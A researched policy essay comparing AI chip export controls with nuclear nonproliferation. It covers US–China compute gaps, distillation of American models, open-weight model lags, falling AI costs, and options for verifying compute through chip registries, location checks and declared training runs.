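In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared two possible US policies. Under a transactional policy, Trump would let Chinese companies rent American computing power only through the large US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the government would restrict rented access, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales to China. For each policy, Rhodium considered two cases, one in which China succeeds in greatly expanding its own chip production and one in which it does not. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use.

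| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

American policy matters most while China still depends on foreign chips. Strict enforcement would more than triple the gap by 2030 if Chinese production stays weak, but would increase it by only two-thirds if production grows strongly, because China's own factories would replace many of the chips that the controls blocked.

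Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is more likely than either, because Trump may fear Chinese retaliation and his advisers disagree. It also argues that neither policy makes sense unless the government first stops smuggling and unregulated renting. A transactional policy, for example, gives the United States little influence over Chinese customers who can get the same chips elsewhere.

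The scenarios compare amounts of computing power, so a 12-fold gap doesn't mean that American models would be 12 times better or any particular number of months ahead. More efficient methods could let Chinese developers do more with their share, although American developers can use many of those methods too.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls push China to build a chip industry that the United States will one day be unable to restrict. This resembles the argument about the American enrichment monopoly in the 1970s, when customers who could no longer count on the United States had more reason to support enrichment plants elsewhere.

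In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China's technological progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. He recommends keeping restrictions targeted and combining them with sustained investment in American innovation. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* summarises the worry that very broad restrictions will weaken American companies without clear gains in security.

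The controls could help China's chip industry develop faster by giving its equipment makers more customers. A Chinese chipmaker that can't buy ASML's machines has to use domestic ones, which gives the companies that build them income and practice. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, an article in American Affairs, Chinese companies and officials have responded to the controls by trying to advance the whole industry on a shorter schedule, and the government has made domestic chipmaking equipment its top industrial priority.

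This effect is probably real, but China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022, so lifting the controls wouldn't remove that ambition. Jensen Huang and others who favour more sales argue that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. But Rhodium describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant. If so, sales may not keep China dependent, because Chinese officials can limit purchases whenever domestic chips are good enough.

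Selling chips to China also immediately reduces the American lead. CFR calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the self-reliance argument. Suppose the critics are completely right, and strict enforcement makes China's chip industry succeed while a transactional policy leaves it weak. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but the gap in 2027 would be twelvefold under strict enforcement and sevenfold under the transactional policy. Strict enforcement would therefore widen the lead in 2027 without narrowing it in 2030, so the critics' case depends on what happens after 2030, when a successful Chinese industry could keep growing and sell chips to other countries.

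How much the next few years matter depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and other supporters of tighter controls think that fully automated AI research could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage. They also argue that it would be too risky for the United States to slow its own development for safety unless China slows down too. Jensen Huang and his allies expect AI to keep improving more gradually. If they are right, the United States gains less from a temporary lead and has more reason to worry about creating a permanent Chinese competitor.

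The self-reliance argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that controls will work for ever, and to invest at home while they last. It is a weaker reason to abandon them now, because China is already pursuing self-reliance and still has too few chips.

### One leading state and no treaty

A group of supplier governments wrote the nuclear export rules, which rest on a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The chip controls come mainly from the United States, though the Netherlands and Japan also restrict some chipmaking equipment. No broad treaty commits other countries to enforce the American rules. The United States instead claims legal authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology.

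A government acting alone can change export controls quickly. The November rule took effect four days after officials made it public, whereas a single member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can block a change to the group's rules. But one government can also reverse itself quickly, as the United States did with its country-tier rule. Even within the US government, responsibility is unclear. The Commerce Department normally writes export rules, but officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

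Other countries also have less reason to cooperate on chip controls than on nuclear ones. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful technology, and most benefited when their neighbours did the same. Malaysia and Thailand get no comparable benefit from keeping chips out of China, and they may lose investment in data centres. The Commerce Department relies instead on threats, warning that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter licensing or the blacklisting of companies involved. The American Action Forum says that rules in Europe and Asia have usually been looser than American ones, which lets foreign companies take the sales that American companies give up. This matters more for older chips and equipment than for the best AI chips, which have few foreign substitutes.

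Governments own the big enrichment companies and can tell them to refuse a customer, although West Germany's agreement with Brazil shows that state ownership has not removed the temptation to sell. Nvidia is a private company whose shareholders want access to the Chinese market, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, can appeal directly to the president. Trump told CNBC that his intervention had been "very important" in getting Huang reinstated, while the Justice Department was investigating one of Nvidia's former customers.

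China can also bargain over the controls. In late October 2025, the two governments agreed to a trade truce in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies owned by those already on it. The suspension was for one year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). Allied governments may hesitate to pass matching restrictions and lose sales if the United States might give up its own restrictions in a trade deal.

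## Can AI capability spread without the chips?

AI capability can spread to people who have few advanced chips, because anyone with a trained model's files can copy them, which is impossible with enriched uranium. In 2026 the best downloadable models were about four to seven months behind the leading ones. Developers also train their own models on the answers of stronger ones, and the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Chips still determine how many copies someone can run and strongly affect who reaches a new level first. Chip controls can therefore delay a capability and help preserve a lead, but they can't stop the capability from spreading.

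### Copying a trained model

A state that has one kilogram of highly enriched uranium must repeat all the separative work to make a second. Model weights are a computer file, so they can be copied without repeating the training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The copy works as well as the original, which its owner still has.

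Whoever has a copy of a model's weights also avoids training, which Sastry and colleagues describe as the part of AI development that needs the most compute. Pakistan still had to build a plant and run it for years after A. Q. Khan brought it centrifuge know-how, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product. Running the model takes some engineering, but much less tacit knowledge than nuclear programmes struggled to acquire.

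Many developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can remove the file from its website but can't recall the copies people already have. Other developers, including Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use the models over the internet. A spy or a dishonest employee could still steal these weights and immediately have a leading model instead of an open one some months older. In a related case in 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

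### What it takes to run a copy

A computer needs to keep a model's weights in fast memory to respond at a useful speed. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $520,000, compared with $800 million for the 20,000 chips that might train a leading model. A government under export controls could probably obtain 13 chips. Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models that fit on a home computer's graphics processor match the leading models of a year or less before.

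One copy of a model can serve many people, but not a whole country. Each extra user or AI agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) needs more computation. In mid-2026, demand for tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

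A country short of chips can therefore obtain a strong model without being able to use it widely. That limit matters little for a small task, such as finding a flaw in one program, but it matters a great deal if the country wants to run millions of agents on scientific research or put AI into every factory.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measures the lag by finding how long ago the best private models scored as well as the best open-weight ones do now.

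| Ability tested | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Overall index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Understanding pictures of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The overall gap in May was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. The later figures cover narrower abilities, so they don't show that the overall gap has grown since.

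The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make their models look better than they are. The private tests therefore probably give the better estimate, though the analysis doesn't cover the newest models. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to keep trailing but warns that a single figure doesn't show which abilities they lack.

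Even ten months is short compared with the time nuclear weapons took to spread. The Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and most countries have never tested one.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger private model without having its weights. The developer asks that model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to Chinese developers because they can reuse the answer to one expensive question repeatedly (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026).

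In a 2024 project cited in the same article, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to improve a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The project needed little computing power because Alibaba had already done the compute-intensive training. Distillation can add skills to an existing model with little computing power, but someone has to build that model first.

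Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). An export rule that covers only chips doesn't prevent this.

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) claims that they extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million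 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

American companies had made similar accusations earlier in the year. In February Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three of the six companies, according to Just Security.

The Chinese commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to the country's own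 technological strength.

China is right that distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and China's reply doesn't address the agencies' claim that the six companies broke such terms. An American official told Reuters, however, that in private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

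### How much does distillation explain?

The same American official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has a reason to prefer its own explanation. If distillation is the main cause, the narrowing gap is weaker evidence against American chip controls, whereas the United States can do much less about gains that come mainly from Chinese engineering.

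The public evidence doesn't settle the question. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its V3 model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1% of the training data. But a small number of well-chosen solutions can greatly improve a model's reasoning late in training, so distillation may still have been important.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has inconsistent dates. They write that the company distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek may have used those two models for later updates, but they can't explain the performance of the original R1, which came out in January 2025. Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a lot of time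 and money, but the agencies haven't published enough to show that it matters more than everything else those companies do.

Distillation is also better suited to catching up than to overtaking, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. A company could still get ahead by distilling some skills and developing others itself, so Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went too far when he concluded in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us". But the Shanghai researchers warned that their own method could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation.

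### The falling cost of a given capability

Even without copying anyone, a developer can wait for AI to become cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of an Epoch AI study. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach each score at different dates. Getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

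Suppose a job costs $1 million with today's cheapest suitable model. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the same job will cost about $77,000 after one year and about $5,900 after two. A small business could then afford work that previously only a government or a large company could.

The cost could fall faster or slower than this. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, so part of the early drop may come from competition rather than better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, which would reduce the $1 million bill to $10,000 to $40,000 after two years. Benchmarks are also easier than real work, where people must check the results and correct mistakes.

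These estimates cover the cost of using a model, not of training one. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for training, which creates a problem for any rule based on a fixed amount of training compute. Enrichment also became cheaper when centrifuges replaced diffusion plants, but that change took decades.

### Are chip controls futile?

A country without enough chips could download an open model, improve it by distillation and wait for costs to fall. Critics can reasonably ask what chip controls achieve if that country will have today's best AI in a year anyway.

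The usual reply is that more efficient methods also help whoever has the most compute. Suppose one country has 12 times as much computing power as another, and a new method makes every chip 13 times as productive in both. The second country can now do more than the first could before, but the first can still do 12 times as much as the second. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) similarly argues that open models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because those companies are also making each level of performance cheaper.

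This suggests a rough way to convert a lead in compute into time. Rhodium Group projected that strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027. If costs fall 13-fold a year, Chinese companies would need about a year of progress to do as much AI work of a given quality as the United States could do at the start of that year. Under the looser, transactional policy, Rhodium projected a 7-fold lead, which is equivalent to about nine months. Strict enforcement would therefore add only two or three months to the 2027 lead. If costs fell more slowly, at 5-fold a year, a 12-fold lead would be equivalent to about a year and a half.

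That calculation is only a rough guide to scale, because it treats the price of using AI as a measure of the computing power needed and ignores training. Nuclear export controls helped delay some weapons programmes for decades, while chip controls probably delay a given AI capability by months or a year or two.

Ways around a chip shortage, such as using open-weight models, also depend partly on chips. Z.ai, a Chinese company, needed chips to train GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026. If controls leave such companies with fewer chips, their open models may come out later or be weaker. Open models' lag behind the frontier grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, but too many other things changed in those months to attribute the increase to the controls.

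How useful a short delay is depends on the danger. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A criminal doesn't need better AI than anyone else to do this, so chip controls are a weak defence against such attacks once the model is public. They are more useful in military competition, because an army with better AI and more capacity to run it keeps an advantage even while its rival improves.

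### Controls on the models themselves

Governments have also tried to control models directly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026).

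Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

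By 27 June the administration had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models. OpenAI had also agreed to let the administration screen users of OpenAI's new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

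Cody argues that the government couldn't sustain the ban while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. That may have contributed, but Anthropic also agreed to extra safeguards before the ban ended, so officials may have got what they wanted. The ban also showed that a government can cut off a private model within hours or days. Anthropic's customers used Fable 5 over the internet and never had the weights. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would have left every downloaded copy working.

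The American government has since kept some control over new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, but notes that the administration hasn't published its framework. So outsiders don't know which models it covers. Nuclear exporters, by contrast, can look up which goods need a licence.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed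 technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The exemption for public technology is sensible, since China can't recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded. But Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and Beijing could slow their spread by refusing permission to publish new ones. Its draft would instead make licensing simpler for publication than for other exports.

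## Could AI computing be inspected as enrichment is?

Inspectors could already find large AI data centres and count the chips inside, but they couldn't yet confirm what the chips were doing without learning secrets the owners want to protect. Most of the hardware that might solve this problem is years from use. IAEA inspectors have an easier task at an enrichment plant, which has few uses and holds little else of military value. The United States may soon require some way of checking where exported chips end up, but that wouldn't show what the chips are used for.

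### How inspection can reveal too much

A government that admits inspectors can prove it is keeping a promise, but may also reveal its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Two rivals would often save money by limiting their weapons, and neither would need to trust the other if both allowed inspectors to go anywhere. They rarely allow this because such inspectors can also recruit spies or choose targets for an attack.

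Coe and Vaynman describe the trade-off with a mathematical model of two countries, one that promises not to arm and one that monitors it. Let *p* be the chance that monitoring reveals cheating. The promise is believable only if *p* is above the minimum needed to deter cheating. That minimum is higher if a country could arm quickly or gain a lot by arming. But the access that raises *p* also gives the monitoring country a military advantage. If *p* is above some maximum, that country would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.

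An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Suppose a country would cheat unless the chance of detection were at least 70%, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating would expose too much. Then no amount of inspection would satisfy both sides. If inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, there would be no maximum, and the model predicts that the two countries could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

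The historical evidence comes from arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This left other governments unsure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Iran, after two bombing campaigns, is similarly reluctant to say where its uranium is.

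This theory also helps explain why inspectors concentrate on bomb material rather than on bombs. Enrichment is slow and usually happens at a few large plants. A country could build a weapon from the material faster, and at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more of its armed forces to be equally confident.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would see.

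Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on both properties and then studied the agreements that governments had reached or failed to reach.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements faced few problems over inspection | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
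| Military use hard to recognise | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Several agreements, some with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

The most useful cases are technologies that changed category, as satellites did. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. By the late 1970s satellites had many more uses, and a spacecraft that could repair one could also damage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration worried that inspections would disclose military secrets. Relations between the two countries also worsened after the Soviet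 invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but the first talks had already stalled.

The study is weaker evidence about AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the technologies' ratings themselves, and only five cases fell into the worst category. They also left out components such as microprocessors and methods of industrial production, so none of their cases closely resembles an agreement about computing power.

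### Enrichment plants and data centres

Enrichment plants have low distinguishability because the same machines can make reactor fuel or weapon material. But they also have low integration, so even complete access to one would tell a foreign inspector little about a country's aircraft or tanks. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military concern. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

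A large data centre is easier to find than a centrifuge plant but does worse on both properties, because the same chips can do civilian or military work and serve nearly every industry. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the largest data centres between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where one fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category. They suggest that governments restrict harmful actions instead of the technology, although governments would then discover a violation only after the damage was done. Another option is to inspect only very large training runs. Few companies can train a leading model, so an agreement limited to these runs would affect much less of the economy than one covering all AI. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because training chips may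 share a building with chips doing secret or commercial work.

### What could an inspector check?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed methods to monitor, verify or restrict AI computing and rates how ready each one is. "Near-term" means the method needs engineering but no fundamental research. The ratings below are from April 2026.

| Check | Readiness | What it would show | What else it might disclose |
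|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | How many chips each owner has | A country's total computing capacity |
| Location and power use of data centres | Usable now for rough estimates | Where large sites are and how hard they are working | Possible targets, and how often sites break down |
| Location reports from chips | Near-term using software | Roughly where each chip is | Where customers keep their equipment |
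| Records of training runs | Billing data usable now, proof of training needs research | How much computation a run took | Training methods and the pace of experiments |
| Hardware that attests to its own use | Needs research | Whether a specific claim about a computing job is true | Little from one answer, more from many combined |
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now | Whether the site matches its declaration | Whatever inspectors see there |

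A chip registry would resemble the accounts kept at nuclear sites. The manufacturer would give each advanced chip a unique identity, and its owners would report every sale or move until the chip was destroyed. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the 14 nm generation or better in 2023, which makes it easier to start the record at the factory. Because chips are separate objects, an accurate count should match the registry exactly, which never happens with uranium accounts. But the registry wouldn't show what anyone uses a chip for.

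Power use gives a rough idea of a site's activity. Electricity meters can show that a site is running at full capacity for weeks, and infrared images can reveal a large undeclared site. Other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can look like AI training in power data, and Ansari found no published study of how often this causes false alarms. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the data centre cooperated.

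Software that identifies AI training with 95% accuracy could still produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of a site's 1,000 computing jobs are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind of job. It would flag about 59 jobs, and inspectors would have to ask for details of roughly 50 jobs that were not AI training.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km and the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Timings from several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system using a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

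Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they need the figures for billing. These records can show that a customer is doing a very large amount of computing, but anyone using them has to trust the company to be honest. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical method of checking the amount of training computation developers report.

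A proposed proof of training would give inspectors better evidence. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and keep a record of the data used. An inspector could then confirm the record by repeating only a small part of the training and checking that it produced the next saved copy. Weights and training data are among a company's most valuable secrets, so one suggestion is to do the checking on a computer that both sides trust. A true record of one run wouldn't prove that the developer had declared all its runs, so inspectors would still need to account for the other chips.

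Hardware attestation could reveal less, because a protected part of the chip would produce a signed statement about the work done, such as the amount of computation, without including the data or the model. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary features, which were developed to protect cloud customers' data. Ansari reports that these features didn't yet work across many chips at once, whereas a leading training run uses thousands.

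Building reliable meters into AI chips would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, China may already be making its current best chips on its own machines, according to the AI Futures Project's forecast. Ansari warns that governments may lose their chance to require such meters once advanced chipmaking is no longer concentrated in a few companies.

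Ansari argues that the hardware can be open to tampering as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal. Inspectors would still have to visit and examine some of the chips, which takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The checks that would be most useful for a treaty, such as metering and proof of training, are also the furthest from ready.

### The Chip Security Act

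Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported advanced chips have a security mechanism that helps detect diversion to prohibited destinations. The department could choose among several methods, including site inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By July, Senate negotiators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

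*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. The final text had still not appeared the next day. The measures have a good chance of becoming law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

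The chip industry disagrees with the bill's sponsors about whether the checks would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Ansari's near-term rating for software checks suggests Foster is probably right about the basic method.

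A more serious concern, raised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that mandatory location features could create new weaknesses in the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location signals can protect privacy and would let officials approve more exports with less fear of smuggling. The security risk depends largely on which method the Commerce Department chooses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also points out that the March version allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

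Even if the checks work well, they will differ from IAEA inspections. They would help the United States enforce its own export rules, and foreign owners of chips would get no matching right to check American data centres. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China denounced the three measures in July. A treaty with China would need checks that both governments could use and trust.

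### Lessons from nuclear verification

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expresses "qualified optimism" that governments could agree on such checks. Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, studied agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used system of checks had no known major failures, but weaker systems did fail, including the IAEA's in Iraq before 1991.

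Baker compares governments' possible objections to AI inspections with similar or worse things they have already accepted. A country might not want to disclose where its data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A company might not want inspectors near its chips, but countries have allowed inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuges. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while soft covers hid their design. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

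This optimism depends on engineers developing private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and on governments starting with a limited system that they can strengthen later. The IAEA's powers grew this way, starting with research reactors. An American check on chips' locations might provide some early experience, but it would be a poor start if other countries saw it as surveillance.

The nuclear record is less encouraging than it first appears. It covers only inspection systems that governments accepted, so it leaves out negotiations that collapsed over secrecy, as the anti-satellite talks did. Few countries have seriously tested the strongest systems, and Baker calls the IAEA's wider powers under the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. Iran has shown since 2021 that a country can withdraw from the strongest checks and keep its nuclear programme.

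### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley is more doubtful that better technology will lead to an agreement, and explains why with an imagined treaty between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before starting it. This would warn each side of what the other was doing, but wouldn't limit how powerful AI could become.

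National laws would require AI developers and data centres to keep records that reveal any tampering. A joint technical office would compare these records with each country's inventory of chips, and could ask for a visit if they didn't match. The office would need to act during the training run, because a warning comes too late once a developer has trained and copied a dangerous model. Nuclear inspectors face the same kind of time limit because of breakout time.

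Suppose an American data centre has 100,000 registered chips and declares a run that uses 60,000 of them. The joint office also has to confirm that the other 40,000 aren't part of a second, undeclared run. Some may be serving customers and others running work for an intelligence agency. Their total computation wouldn't show whether they were doing one large job or thousands of small ones. Network records might, but they could also reveal to China how the site works and which parts support the American military.

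The United States would probably respond by sharing less. China would then be less certain that the United States was complying, and Chinese critics of the treaty could demand more access, which American officials would find even more threatening. Better analysis could make both problems worse, because software that finds undeclared runs could also combine the treaty's records with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to work out a company's plans. Each country would also have to consider what its rival's future AI might learn from records stored today. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

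How much doubt a government can accept about a treaty is a political judgment that technical evidence can't settle. In early 1963, for example, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise use any remaining doubt to argue that the whole agreement was unverifiable.

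Both countries must also want the treaty. If they expect neither to get far ahead, each may value warning of the other's progress more than its own secrecy. But if the leading country thinks a short lead could become permanent, it has little reason to tell its rival what it is doing.

### When does better monitoring help?

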